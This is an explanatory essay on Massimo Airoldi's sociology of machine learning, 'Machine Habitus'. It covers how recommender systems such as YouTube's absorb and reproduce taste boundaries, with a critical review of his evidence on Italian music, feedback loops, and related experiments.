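# Massimo Airoldi on how algorithms reproduce social inequality

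## Machine habitus and how society enters an algorithm

Massimo Airoldi is a sociologist at the University of Milan who studies taste, consumption and the software that now influences much of both. His book *Machine Habitus* (2021) proposes a sociology of machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Airoldi argues that such software absorbs the classifications and hierarchies of the society that produces its data, acts on them, and so helps to reproduce them. He takes the term "habitus", and most of his theory, from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's account of how inequality persists.

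The book grew out of Airoldi's research on music. For his doctorate, finished in 2017, he used YouTube data to study the tastes of Italian listeners. During that period, *Follow the algorithm* (Airoldi, Beraldo and Gandini, 2016) used the site's lists of related videos to reconstruct how viewers group music. The hope was to learn about society from the recommendations. In a recorded conversation, *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, 2022), Airoldi later called that hope "quite an illusion", because the recommender also shapes the viewing that it records. He wanted to write about this but had no angle until early one morning in spring 2019, when it occurred to him that the culture inside the code works as a kind of "pseudo-habitus". He tells that story in a Finnish interview, *Konehabitus nyt! Bourdieulainen tutkimus algoritmien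 yhteiskunnassa* (Rannisto and Tikka, 2023).

### Inequality without a plan

Airoldi's doctoral thesis, *Digital Distinction*, begins with a night on the outskirts of Milan. He heard unusual music through his window and followed it to a large Chinese-Japanese restaurant. A DJ was playing *musica neomelodica*, contemporary pop from Naples, and working-class men and women in their forties were dancing around the tables. Airoldi describes himself as someone who listens to many kinds of music and does not judge, but at the door he felt a disgust that was "neither rational, nor entirely conscious".

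Bourdieu's theory, which he developed by studying 1960s France, holds that a reaction like that has a social history. The theory starts from social position, meaning a family's money, schooling and connections. A child who grows up in a given position acquires a habitus, a set of lasting dispositions that come from those conditions and guide what the person does and likes. Bourdieu compares this process to the way people learn to recognise familiar faces, through contact and without being given rules.

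Habitus then shapes taste, both what people enjoy and how they enjoy it, and Bourdieu thought the "how" mattered more. Educated listeners learn to attend to the form of a work, and can do so with a kitsch song as easily as with Bach, while people without such training tend to judge a work by its content or its use. Finally, some tastes, along with the knowledge and credentials that go with them, bring social advantage, and Bourdieu calls these cultural capital. The term covers a person's ease with culture, the books and paintings a family owns, and diplomas, which are the easiest of the three to convert into money.

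Suppose one of the dancers in the restaurant has a daughter who grows up listening to Neapolitan pop, while a lawyer's daughter across town grows up listening to Bach. Each finds her own music natural. Years later, both interview for a job with an employer who also grew up on Bach. The employer finds the lawyer's daughter easier to talk to, mistakes that ease for ability, and hires her. Her children grow up listening to Bach too. Nobody, including the employer, meant to hold the dancer's family back.

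When Airoldi felt disgust at the restaurant door, he drew a symbolic boundary, which is a distinction that people (or, in his later work, algorithms) make between kinds of people or things, such as serious and trivial music. A social boundary is an unequal division of resources and opportunities, such as jobs and degrees, between groups. A taste boundary is a symbolic boundary that becomes visible in what people consume together and what they keep apart. If people who listen to Neapolitan pop hardly ever listen to jazz, there is a taste boundary between the two genres. Establishing a social boundary would also require evidence that the two audiences differ in schooling, money or prospects.

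Airoldi tried to show this in the thesis with a survey of 1,591 users of a public library network north-west of Milan. Respondents who used musical taste to set themselves apart were mainly male, highly educated and of higher class, and the listeners they looked down on were more likely to be less educated, lower-class and female. He calls the connection with social background relatively loose, and library users don't represent Italy's population as a whole. The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In a large British study from the 2000s, which Airoldi discusses, Tony Bennett and colleagues found that taste varied with class and education but did not think people used it to mark rank. Two of those colleagues, Mike Savage and Modesto Gayo, later reanalysed the same data and found middle-class listeners with marked dislikes, which seems much closer to Bourdieu's account.

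### How a machine acquires dispositions

*Machine Habitus* applies the concept of habitus, developed to describe people, to software. In the book's definition, which Malte Rödl quotes in his review for *Science & Technology Studies*, a machine habitus consists of the "cultural dispositions and propensities" that a learning system picks up from data, much as a person picks them up from society. Airoldi calls this process machine socialization and models its three steps on a human upbringing. A streaming service's music recommender goes through all three.

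The first step is design, which Airoldi labels *deus in machina* and likens to a person's genes. Engineers decide what the recommender has to predict. Predicting whether a listener will play a song to the end, for example, would favour different music from predicting whether she will come back to it in a year. They also decide how many surprises to mix in with familiar songs. By Airoldi's account, YouTube around 2015 treated two videos as related if many people watched both in the same session. Choices like these carry the designers' assumptions about what counts as relevant, but they do not determine what the system will do. In the handbook chapter *Computational Authority in Platform Society*, Airoldi (2023) argues that developers set the goal but do not script the working model, which emerges statistically from the data.

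Training comes second. The system learns from a global data context, the general body of data it processes before it is used by any particular person. Airoldi compares this to the socialization of early childhood. For the recommender, the data are the listening histories of a great many people. If people who play Neapolitan pop seldom play jazz, the model will place the two far apart, even though nothing in the data labels Neapolitan pop as vulgar. Guilherme Cavalcante Silva, reviewing the book for the journal *Tecnoscienza*, highlights Airoldi's attention to "trainers", all the people who prepare the data, many of them without knowing that they do.

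In the third step the system adapts to a local data context, the data of the particular users it serves. This corresponds to what adults pick up later, from a workplace or a circle of friends. A new listener plays some songs, and the recommender adjusts. It feels personal to her. Airoldi denies that it is, in a line that Silva quotes: "There is nothing personal in automated music recommendation." Her taste came from conditions that she shares with many others, so a system that learns her taste learns something about a social position. (What it then recommends also alters what she plays next, which feeds back into the data.)

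All three steps apply to supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples with the right answer attached, such as emails that people have marked as spam. An unsupervised system gets no answers and looks for groupings in whatever data it receives. According to Rödl, Airoldi holds that such a system goes through design and local adaptation but skips the middle step, because it has no global data context. This seems to mean that the system has learned nothing general from earlier examples, and that its first exposure to the social world is the data it is put to work on. That fits a program that sorts customers into clusters, but it fits current AI less well. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn mostly from vast amounts of unlabelled text, which seems a clear example of a global data context. Whether a system trains on general data before use seems to matter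 more than whether the data are labelled.

The book's opening example shows the local step almost by itself. Two artists, Salvatore Iaconesi and Oriana Persico, made a chatbot called IAQOS (Italian initials for "open-source neighbourhood artificial intelligence") for Torpignattara, a multicultural and fairly disadvantaged district of Rome. According to Airoldi, they did not pre-train this simple neural network on general collections such as Google News or Twitter. They put it on a tablet in a pushchair, took it through the streets and let residents talk to it. HER, the company that supplied the technology, describes the chatbot on its page *Artificial Intelligence* as a "new baby" that lives on whatever data the community decides to give it. Thirty-three local businesses hosted boxes for the project, and the local primary school took part.

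Airoldi says that IAQOS learned Italian with the connotations it has among people of a certain background in Torpignattara, and that a chatbot pushed around a rich quarter would have learned something else. This illustrates well what "socialized" means, but the rich quarter is hypothetical, and Airoldi has no second chatbot to compare. IAQOS may also not have started as a completely blank slate. HER states that it can deal with 54 languages, which it is unlikely to have learned from passers-by alone, so it probably included some ready-made language component.

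### The argument, premise by premise

Without the vocabulary, the reasoning is short:

1. Data about what people say, choose and listen to carry the marks of their social position.
2. Learning systems extract regularities from data.
3. So the outputs of learning systems express the regularities of social position.

The first premise is Bourdieu's, and Airoldi's survey supports it only as far as the "relatively loose" connection he reports allows. The second is close to a definition of machine learning. But the conclusion does not quite follow, because a system extracts the regularities that help it meet its objective, and these need not be the ones that track class. A recommender could do well by matching songs on tempo, or by detecting that people want quieter music at night. Pooling millions of users could also hide differences that are clear in a single city. Research on the outputs is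 therefore needed to show whether they still reflect the social position present in the data.

Rama and Airoldi (2025), in *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*, found class-based regularities in the lifestyles and tastes that popular chatbots gave to fictional people, as the argument predicts. They attribute these regularities partly to the design of the services. The study is qualitative, though, and a chatbot that describes a working-class character's taste may be repeating what people write about the working class rather than what working-class people like. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, regard it as an open empirical question whether language models can reproduce actual taste, and describe the models as "remarkable if inconsistent parrots of public attitudes and opinions".

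### Can a machine have a habitus?

A sociologist might accept everything so far and still object to the word "habitus". In Bourdieu's theory, a habitus belongs to a living person with a body, who acquired it over years and has something to lose. People compete in fields, areas of social life with their own rules and prizes, and they use their capital to defend or improve their place. A recommender has dispositions but no place of its own to defend. If its suggestions succeed, the company that owns it gains, but the software gains no status. The sociologist might therefore prefer to call its dispositions a "statistical pattern".

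Airoldi accepts that machines have no consciousness or real understanding, and he describes machine habitus to Rannisto and Tikka as an automatic body language without a body. Yet machines "contribute practically to the reproduction of society", he writes in a passage that Rödl quotes, and this practical effect is enough for his purposes. He can also point out that Bourdieu never based habitus on understanding. People act on it without reflection, just as the disgust in the restaurant came before any reason for it. If a disposition can have social effects through a person who is unaware of it, the machine's lack of awareness is a weaker objection than it seems.

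This reply answers the point about consciousness better than the point about having a stake, and it leaves open what the word "habitus" adds. The word implies that the regularities in a model come from somebody's living conditions, so a researcher should ask whose. It also implies that a disposition applies to cases it has never met, as when a recommender places a song released that morning. Both ideas are useful, but "learned regularities of social origin, applied to new cases" would convey the same at greater length. The concept helps researchers decide where to look but predicts rather little by itself. Airoldi sometimes claims no more for it than that. He said in the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society conversation that the idea first appealed to him as a metaphor, and he tells Rannisto and Tikka that it can serve as a useful heuristic.

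How well the concept of habitus fits also varies between machines, more than Airoldi allows. In the Finnish interview, he maintains that a spam filter and a large language model are not very different, since both learn from the cultural traces of the social world and repeat its order. That seems right about the source of their dispositions. But Bourdieu's habitus is transposable, meaning that a person applies the same scheme to music, food and furniture, which is why their tastes in such different things are related. A spam filter only sorts mail, while a language model will give an opinion on furniture as well as music, so in this respect it comes much nearer to what Bourdieu meant. Both are less durable than a human habitus, because a company can retrain a model but a person can't redo their childhood, although Airoldi thinks that Bourdieu made the human habitus too rigid.

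Airoldi also acknowledges a drawback of the analogy. In his 2023 chapter, he warns that stressing the autonomy of learning systems can slide into "soft anthropomorphism" and make it harder to establish who is responsible for the results. If managers can claim that they do not control their artificial agent, no one is held responsible for a discriminatory decision. The design step gives some protection because it includes the people who chose the goal, but only if researchers trace the results back to them.

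### The charge of redundancy

Some of this will be familiar to readers from science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other and has long counted objects as participants in social life. Airoldi's chapter retells a well-known example from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, in which hotel managers attach metal weights to room keys so that careless guests are less likely to lose them. The weight does part of the manager's work, and readers who accept that an object can do this will accept that an algorithm can too. Rödl therefore finds some of the book redundant for this audience. Silva says more bluntly that if the message were only that algorithms are social agents, Airoldi "came too late to the party" by more than a decade. But Silva thinks the book goes further by explaining how machines become socialized and what they then do in society.

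Airoldi anticipated the criticism. He writes that his purpose is "to restate the obvious in a sociologically less obvious fashion" and so cross the border between disciplines. He wants the book to explain AI to sociologists, and sociology (especially Bourdieu's) to readers interested in AI. He also answers that learning systems differ from the weights on hotel keys. A weight is the same for every guest, whereas a recommender changes its predictions with the data its users produce, so its behaviour depends on who those users are.

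Airoldi adds to Rannisto and Tikka's criticism. He argues that scholars of science and technology have mostly analysed local technical practices and particular relations between people and machines, without really trying to identify the large-scale regularities that interest him. Computer scientists have done most of the empirical work at that scale, and he finds it short on theory.

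## The feedback loop and the evidence from music on YouTube

Airoldi looked for regularities at that scale on YouTube, where he also encountered the feedback loop, the idea central to his argument. In a feedback loop, an algorithm's output changes what people do, and what they do becomes the algorithm's next input. In 2015, YouTube's loop was simple enough to follow step by step.

Suppose many Italians watch a song by the rapper Fedez and one by the rapper Emis Killa in the same session, so YouTube lists the two videos as related. A new visitor then plays the Fedez song, sees the Emis Killa song listed beside it and clicks. YouTube adds her session to the count of shared sessions that led it to link the videos.

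In the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society conversation, Airoldi cites other researchers' claim that about 70 per cent of views on YouTube depended on related videos. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* gives about the same share for YouTube's recommendation algorithm as a whole, so related videos alone may have accounted for less. Some views that followed a recommendation might also have happened without it. The new visitor, for example, might have searched for Emis Killa anyway. The 70 per cent is therefore better read as an upper limit on the recommender's direct influence than as a measure of it.

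YouTube has since replaced this system. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender built by adapting a large language model and in production by October 2025. It gives each video a short code computed from its text, images and sound, learns from users' watch histories, and generates the codes of videos that a particular user is likely to choose next. Training still makes the codes of videos that people often watch together more similar, and the model still learns from clicks, so the feedback loop remains even without the simple count of pairs.

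### Influence in both directions

Airoldi thinks software and its users influence each other. Airoldi and Rokka (2022), in *Algorithmic consumer culture*, point out that when a listener skips a recommended song, or hides an advertisement without thinking about it, the system learns from this and adjusts its next suggestions. If Italian listeners grew tired of rap and started mixing it with old ballads, the links between videos would eventually change to match.

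Airoldi did not invent this account, and he and Rokka say where it comes from. Rob Kitchin and Martin Dodge wrote in 2011 that "the models analyze the world and the world responds to the models". Blake Hallinan and Ted Striphas described a "closed commercial loop" in 2016, and the British sociologist David Beer had written about recursive algorithms in between. (An algorithm is recursive when its output becomes part of its next input.)

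The closest forerunner of *Machine Habitus* is probably *Loops, ladders and links* (Fourcade and Johns, 2020), which compares how people learn from society with how machines learn from data. It already uses Bourdieu's habitus for the human side. Fourcade and Johns argue that both kinds of learning work by accretion, so the more a system has taken in, the less any single new item can change it. They give the example of stock-control software that malfunctioned in the first months of Covid-19 because people were suddenly buying toilet paper and hand sanitizer in quantities unlike anything in its training data.

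Fourcade and Johns also separate grouping from ranking, which helps in reading Airoldi. A recommender that looks for your "nearest neighbours", the users whose taste is most like yours, groups people. A system that scores users and decides whose posts get seen ranks them. The YouTube loop groups people by keeping rap listeners with other rap listeners. Those groups become a hierarchy only through something further, such as an employer who looks down on rap.

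Airoldi's theory does cover that employer. In the 2022 conversation he describes a "second order" feedback loop between individuals and society. People make society through their actions, and society has already shaped them to act that way. The lawyer's daughter and her Bach-loving employer took part in this loop without any software. The recommender's loop runs inside the older one. Listeners click according to a habitus they acquired in society, and the recommendations they receive become part of the conditions in which they, and perhaps their children, acquire tastes. Airoldi reads Bourdieu as a theorist of this larger loop, although Bourdieu never used the term, and thinks algorithms may help sociologists notice it.

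However, the recommender's feedback loop can complete a cycle in a day, while the family's takes a generation. Evidence that the first loop exists does not yet show how much it contributes to the second.

### Preserving a pattern and strengthening it

"Reproduction" can mean that a social pattern continues or that it grows stronger. Airoldi uses the word in both senses, and a feedback loop can produce either result. The following illustration, which is not Airoldi's and uses invented behaviour, shows what determines which one occurs.

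Let *c* be the share of views that cross from one genre to another. When listeners choose for themselves, 30 per cent of their views cross. But 70 per cent of all views follow recommendations, which leaves only 30 per cent unaided. If *r* is the share of recommendations that cross genres, then after each round

new *c* = (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.7 × *r*)

Suppose first that the recommender copies the last round, so that *r* equals *c*. The sum is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30, the same as before, so crossing stays at 30 per cent however many times the loop runs.

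Now suppose that the recommender favours whatever most people do, and recommends crossings at the rate *c*²/(*c*² + (1−*c*)²). When *c* is 30 per cent, that rate is about 15.5 per cent, roughly half of what listeners would choose. Total crossing falls to about 20 per cent, then to 13, 11 and 10 in the next rounds, and settles just under 10. It can't go below 9 per cent, because the unaided views alone supply that many crossings.

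The listeners' own taste never changes in this example. The recommender causes all the narrowing, even though it has no rule against mixing genres. If most unaided views had crossed genres, the same formula would have made crossing more common.

A recommender that only copies past behaviour still slows change. Suppose listeners become more adventurous, and their unaided crossing rises from 30 to 40 per cent. With this recommender, total crossing rises to 33 per cent, then 35, then 37, and takes many rounds to catch up. Slowing change in this way may be enough for the weaker sense of "reproduction". To show that YouTube strengthens genre boundaries, a researcher would need to know which of these rules its recommender resembles.

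### Italian music in April 2015

In *The techno-social reproduction of taste boundaries on digital platforms*, Airoldi (2021) argues that genre boundaries persist on YouTube and that users and algorithms both maintain them. Many sociologists of culture had expected the internet to weaken these boundaries because it makes nearly all recorded music available at little or no cost.

Airoldi collected the data for his doctorate in the first two weeks of April 2015. He started with nine songs by Italian artists, taken from near the top, middle and bottom of three annual download charts. For each song he retrieved 25 related videos from YouTube, then the videos related to those, and so on for five rounds, discarding duplicates and anything uploaded from outside Italy. He used YouTube's interface for programmers without logging in, so nobody's viewing history affected the results. The links therefore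 show which videos YouTube treated as related in general. They don't capture the last step of machine socialization, in which a recommender adapts to a particular user.

The published analysis covers 202,509 users and 14,865 videos joined by 70,520 recommendation links. Airoldi inferred the users' tastes from their comments. A user who comments on videos by two different singers connects them, much as a viewer does by watching both.

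He found that the recommender mostly linked videos of the same genre. Most users also stayed within genre boundaries in the music they interacted with, and these boundaries were stronger for some genres than others.

Among the source videos, where the links start, 44 per cent were contemporary Italian pop, 38 per cent were classic Italian pop rock and 9.4 per cent were Italian hip hop. If the recommended videos had the same mix and YouTube had paired them at random, about 35 per cent of links would have stayed within a genre (0.44² + 0.38² + 0.094²). "Largely" implies more than half, which is well above chance but some way short of the complete separation that the word "boundary" suggests.

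The baseline also differs by genre, which affects comparisons of boundary strength. If half of the links from pop videos led to pop and half of those from hip hop videos led to hip hop, the pop share would be only slightly above the 44 per cent expected by chance, while the hip hop share would be more than five times what chance predicts.

Airoldi's thesis maps the same collection slightly differently, with less tidy results. When he used a program to find clusters among the videos, no clear genre groups emerged. This need not contradict the article, because most of the clusters contained mainly pop and rock, so a link between two clusters could still be a link within a genre. When he grouped the videos by artist and looked at the 134 artists with the most comments, three groups appeared: older Italian music, contemporary pop and rap. The map reflected age as well as genre, with artists who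 debuted in the same period lying close together. Some of the apparent boundary between "classic" and "contemporary" music may therefore simply be a difference between generations.

The sample isn't representative of Italian music on YouTube, as Airoldi acknowledges. He repeated the collection, starting instead from a search for the word "musica", and 125 of the 134 artists appeared again in a similar arrangement. This suggests the results didn't depend much on the choice of nine songs, but it doesn't show that they extend to jazz or classical music, where Bourdieu's hierarchy of taste would be easiest to see.

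### Comments as evidence of taste

Comments are an unreliable measure of what people listen to. Of the library users in Airoldi's survey, 51 per cent listened to music on YouTube, but only 16 per cent had ever commented on a video there. People also comment on songs they dislike, so a rap fan who insults a singer under a pop video would count as someone who crosses genres.

A less obvious problem is that most commenters write very little. For one part of the thesis, Airoldi kept only comments that judged the music, which left about 67,000 users with 86,750 links to artists, or roughly 1.3 artists each. Someone who comments on only one artist can't show up in the data as crossing a genre boundary, however varied her listening is. Counting such people as loyal to a genre would make the boundaries look stronger than they are, so a better measure is the share of genre-crossers among people who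 commented on several artists.

The words in the comments may be better evidence than the links. Airoldi sorted the same 134 artists using only the positive and negative terms that people used about them, and got much the same three groups. Listeners called contemporary pop singers "beautiful" and "good", argued about whether rappers had sold out, and praised the older singer-songwriters as poets. The match is a little less striking because he tried other numbers of groups and chose three partly because it was easiest to interpret. But people are unlikely to have learned from a list of related videos to say "poetry" about one singer and "bomb" about another. This is some evidence that listeners brought their own distinctions to the site.

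### What one snapshot can show

Airoldi attributes the persistence of genre boundaries to the combination of socially patterned taste and the algorithmic circulation of music. The data are consistent with that explanation, but also with a recommender that has no influence. By his own account, YouTube linked videos because people watched them together. If Italians keep to their genres because of their upbringing, the links will keep to those genres too, even if nobody ever clicks on one.

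The worked example has the same difficulty. Suppose a researcher visits that site once and finds that 10 per cent of views cross genres. The researcher can't tell from one visit whether the recommender has cut this from, say, 30 per cent, or whether listeners only ever wanted 10 per cent and the recommender reflects that.

Data collected at one time also can't show whether the internet is wearing boundaries down. A boundary that is clear in 2015 may have been much clearer in 1995, so the findings are consistent with a slow decline. They do count against the strongest version of the claim, that online taste has become fluid and individual.

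Silva reports that Airoldi distrusts attempts to trace causal lines from algorithms to social change because they produce technocratic and fatalist accounts. He has a point, since if listeners and recommenders keep altering each other, blaming the algorithm alone will usually be a bad explanation. But a feedback loop involves two causal claims, that viewing changes the links and that the links change viewing. YouTube's design establishes the first. The second needs its own evidence, and wariness of simple explanations is a reason to look for it.

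Computer scientists have studied this problem more formally. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) diagrams the loop over time. Recommendations make people more likely to rate certain items. The system uses those ratings to update its estimate of what people like, then bases its next recommendations on that estimate. People's true preferences, which nobody observes, affect the ratings at every step.

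Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to recover those preferences from a single snapshot. They treat the observed ratings as the sum of the ratings people would have given anyway and the ratings due to the recommender. They call separating the two "impossible without strong modeling assumptions", so they specify exactly how the recommender works and assume its effects are too limited to dominate. The second assumption would be awkward for Airoldi's case, because the size of the recommender's effect is what is in dispute.

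### What time and experiments would add

The most modest improvement would be to follow the same users and videos for several years. Airoldi could then have checked whether changes in the links came before or after changes in listening. YouTube's move to a new kind of recommender would have allowed a rough test. If the same people suddenly began to cross genres more, or less, when the software changed, their upbringing could hardly be the reason. Some streaming data also distinguish the songs listeners picked from those they were offered. CNRS News describes research that uses this distinction to separate "organic" listeners, who treat a service as a personal library, from people who use it more like a radio.

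An experiment can hold taste constant while the recommendations vary. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, did this for political videos. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people and assigned four automated accounts to each. All four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each. Then one account watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed fixed rules. One always took the first suggestion in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random.

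On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the accounts that followed the real person, and the gap was widest for heavy viewers of far-right material. The result may well be different for music, and for the YouTube of 2015, since the company changed its algorithm substantially in 2019. But the same design could easily be used to study music. Accounts could replay the history of a devoted rap listener and then split in the same way, and the researcher would count how often each one left the genre.

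In a further experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues switched accounts from far-right videos to moderate ones. The far-right suggestions essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the account had watched 30 far-right videos or 120. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts that had watched 120. So the accretion that Fourcade and Johns describe seems to apply much more to the homepage than to the sidebar.

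Automated accounts have a serious limitation for Airoldi's theory. The histories they replay come from people who had already used YouTube, perhaps for years, with its recommendations switched on. Any effect those recommendations had on their taste is already in the history, and the experiment counts it as preference. David Beer raises a similar worry about "data coiling", in which repeated loops of data processing have shaped the social world before researchers study it.

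To see whether recommendations change taste, researchers have to vary what people receive. The Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania reports four experiments in which about 9,000 participants got either balanced suggestions or ones slanted towards the politics of the video they had just watched. The slant had little effect on their political beliefs, but the exposure was short, and a habitus is supposed to take years to form. A music version would need to run for months, with some listeners getting suggestions from their usual genres and others getting a mixture. The researchers would then switch the suggestions off and see what people looked for on their own. This would test the worked example's assumption that unaided crossing stays at 30 per cent throughout.

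## When algorithms preserve, shift or mix social distinctions

Airoldi's theory allows that a listener who received mixed suggestions for several months might acquire new tastes, skip everything unfamiliar or cancel her subscription. According to Rödl, *Machine Habitus* classifies encounters between people and algorithms by cultural alignment and information asymmetry. Cultural alignment is how well an algorithm's outputs fit the dispositions of the user, or of society more widely. Information asymmetry is high when the system has a lot of data about the user and she understands little about its aims. It is low when she understands the system well or when it has little data about her.

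| | Outputs fit the user | Outputs don't fit the user |
|---|---|---|
| High asymmetry | Assisting, which reinforces her dispositions | Nudging, which changes them |
| Low asymmetry | Collaborating, in which both produce the result | Misunderstanding, which leaves her disillusioned |

A streaming service with years of data on a rap fan provides assistance when it suggests another rapper and she lets him play without wondering why he came up. If the service suggests a 1970s ballad and she lets that play too, it has nudged her. The surgeon in Airoldi's 2023 chapter is a good example of collaboration, because she knows that she is using an AI system and decides to follow its advice. Airoldi and Rokka cite research in which young women complained that online advertisers kept showing them beauty products and pregnancy tests. The women could see that somebody was targeting them and knew little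 about them beyond their age and sex.

The scheme suits media better than it suits decisions about people. Airoldi's chapter also describes an automated system that rejects a loan application without any direct contact with the applicant. The asymmetry is extremely high in this case, but alignment barely matters because the applicant cannot choose whether to accept or ignore the output.

### Four long-run outcomes

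To classify the effects that build up over time, Airoldi keeps alignment but replaces asymmetry with whether the algorithm works on the local data context of one user or the global context of a whole platform. This again gives four combinations. In their reviews of the book, Rödl calls one of them "boundary normalisation" and Silva calls it "boundary mobilization". Normalization is almost certainly right, because both reviewers describe a process that reinforces the prevailing culture, and Airoldi and Rokka write elsewhere of feedback loops "normalizing" past consumption.

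Boundary differentiation reinforces individual users' culture. Silva's example is the filter bubble, in which a person sees more and more of what she already likes. Boundary fragmentation also acts on individual users, but it pushes them beyond their usual preferences, as when the rap fan is recommended a ballad. In the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society conversation, Airoldi notes that designers of music recommenders deliberately leave some room for such surprises, though he fears that algorithms threaten chance discovery overall.

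Boundary normalization reinforces the culture of the whole platform. Google's autocomplete suggests completions that many other people have used, which makes common phrasings more common. In boundary reconfiguration, a platform changes practices from the top down. Silva's example is Instagram's ranking. If the company changes the ranking criteria, every user has to adapt, whatever they liked before.

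So differentiation and normalization preserve distinctions, fragmentation mixes them, and reconfiguration shifts them. Rödl reports that Airoldi also ranks the four by how much they affect the balance of power in a field, from least to most: differentiation, fragmentation, normalization and reconfiguration.

Whether an algorithm preserves social distinctions depends on which distinctions, and whose, are in question. If a woman in Naples types a query in Neapolitan and accepts a completion in standard Italian, autocomplete has preserved the national ranking of the two languages by changing what she types. Differentiation is similarly complicated, since a service that gives each listener more of the music she already likes leaves her taste unchanged but makes her less like her neighbor.

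A frequent completion becomes a norm only when people start to treat other phrasings as odd or wrong. *Technohybridism* (2026) places Airoldi in a family of theories about loops between classifications and the things they classify, and argues that these theories do not develop this step for patterns of expression. It suggests that machine outputs enter practices in which people already interpret and correct one another. For example, a teacher who marks an uncommon phrasing as a mistake would help make the common one a norm.

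### Music sorted by occasion

The best evidence of mixing in Airoldi's own work is the 2016 YouTube study. Airoldi and colleagues followed the site's related-video links through 22,141 music videos and found 50 tightly connected clusters. In seven of them, the videos shared a listening situation rather than a genre. The researchers call all 50 "crowd-generated music categories".

A cluster of music for studying might put Bach next to electronic music, which would give the lawyer's daughter something in common with a fan of dance music. But it might also contain only quiet piano pieces recorded for studying, which are almost a genre of their own, and then it wouldn't mix social distinctions. Seven of the 50 clusters is 14 per cent, but those seven could contain a much larger or smaller share of the videos.

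It is also unclear which of the four outcomes this would be. Fragmentation is the one that mixes social distinctions, but it concerns nudges to individual users, while these clusters reflect what many people watched. If people were already studying to both Bach and electronic music, YouTube recorded the mixing rather than causing it.

Airoldi later found that YouTube mostly linked videos of the same genre, but he did so by counting links within and between genres. This method can't reveal a category such as music for studying, because it would count a link from Bach to electronic music only as an isolated link between genres. The two findings are therefore easier to reconcile than they look.

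### Do recommenders narrow taste?

Other researchers have found that algorithms seem to expand people's horizons in some cases and limit them in others. Roth (2019) reviews this evidence in *Algorithmic Distortion of Informational Landscapes*, comparing what users intend with what they do, with and without an algorithm's influence. He thinks researchers can best judge these effects by looking at the social processes that the algorithms build on, which is close to Airoldi's view.

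*Algorithmically Created Cultural Tastes*, a paper for a 2025 sociology conference, suggests that the effect of recommendations depends on the listener. It measures variety with an "atypicality" score, based on a network of the genres that go together. In its findings, recommendations generally reduced the variety of genres people heard over time, especially for those who began with broad tastes. People with narrow tastes heard somewhat more variety, but mostly within genre boundaries that matched what they liked at the start. In Airoldi's terms, the change in the first group looks like differentiation and the change in the second like a weak form of fragmentation, though both groups used the same kind of service.

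The conference abstract gives no sample size or effect size, and the pattern could be regression to the mean. Some of the people who listened to an unusually wide range of music in January did so for a temporary reason, such as a festival or a new boyfriend. By June most of them will have returned to their usual range, while people whose listening was narrower than usual in January will on average have broadened it. This would produce narrowing at one end and widening at the other even without a recommender. A comparison with equally adventurous people who rarely use recommendations would help to separate this effect from the recommender's. It would also help to know who made the recommendations, since a listener whose taste narrows may be following an editor's playlist. *Follow the guides* (2021) separates human from algorithmic curation in online music listening.

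Suppose the finding is right, though. The paper suggests that it may mean more inequality, and it's not clear that it does.

 

Sociologists have often found that high-status people are cultural "omnivores" who listen to both highbrow and lowbrow music. If so, a service that narrows broad tastes and widens narrow ones would make the tastes of the privileged and everyone else more alike, so narrowing should be measured separately from inequality.

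### From taste to resources

A boundary between music genres matters for inequality only if people rank the genres and the ranking affects who gets money, jobs or degrees. Otherwise, jazz fans and heavy metal fans could avoid each other's music forever without either group being worse off. A playlist is neither durable nor an institution, so it does not fit the description of social boundaries in *Boundary processes* (Pachucki, Pendergrass and Lamont, 2007) as "more durable and institutionalized social differences".

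There is good evidence on how genres are ranked. In *The nested relationality of perceived legitimacy*, Airoldi (2024) analysed 130,577 YouTube comments that judged music, most of it Italian. Commenters were positive about jazz and blues 96 per cent of the time, about classical music, opera and soundtracks 91 per cent, and about Italian hip hop 67 per cent. The jazz and blues figure is shaky because it rests on six artists and about 100 comments. Airoldi also points out that classical listeners may simply be less keen to criticise in public.

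In their comments, rap listeners judged current Italian rappers against the Italian "old school" of the 1990s and Americans such as Tupac Shakur, so they had their own hierarchy. But they also joined other audiences in treating the singer-songwriter Fabrizio De André as a standard of quality. Several audiences used Gigi D'Alessio, a pop singer from Naples, as an example of bad music. Airoldi calls this structure "nested" because each genre has its own ranking within a broader one that most listeners recognise. A recommender that suggested only rap to a fan could therefore still expose her to a ranking of "authentic" rappers above "commercial" ones.

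The same article connects the broader ranking with education through his survey of Milan-area library users, who named artists they associated with "good" and "bad" music. Among older respondents with a degree, 36 per cent of women and 33 per cent of men named prominent classical artists as good music. Among those without a degree, the figures were 14 and 16 per cent. These figures exclude any artist named by 3 per cent or fewer of a group, so they understate the enthusiasm of groups whose answers were scattered. The groups agreed more about bad music, with D'Alessio and the rapper Fedez each getting more than 60 mentions. Such agreement strengthens the ranking, because D'Alessio's fans could ignore the disdain of graduates alone more easily than a judgment their own neighbours share.

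Jack Webster's *Taste in the platform age* examines new forms of class distinction in music streaming. Everyone with a Spotify account can play the same songs, so owning the right records no longer sets anyone apart. Distinction might survive in how people use the service. Some listeners might take pride in finding music for themselves and look down on those who play whatever the service picks next. That would fit Bourdieu's emphasis on how people enjoy music, but it would be evidence about how listeners rank one another, which need not affect what they earn.

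The evidence about music does not establish a link from ranking to resources. Airoldi's 2024 article measures neither resources nor the effect of algorithms. This gap is partly due to how academics divide their work. Lamont and Molnar (2002) observed that empirical research on boundaries almost always concerns one outcome or subfield. To establish the link, researchers would need to study the people who hand out resources, such as an employer who grew up listening to Bach.

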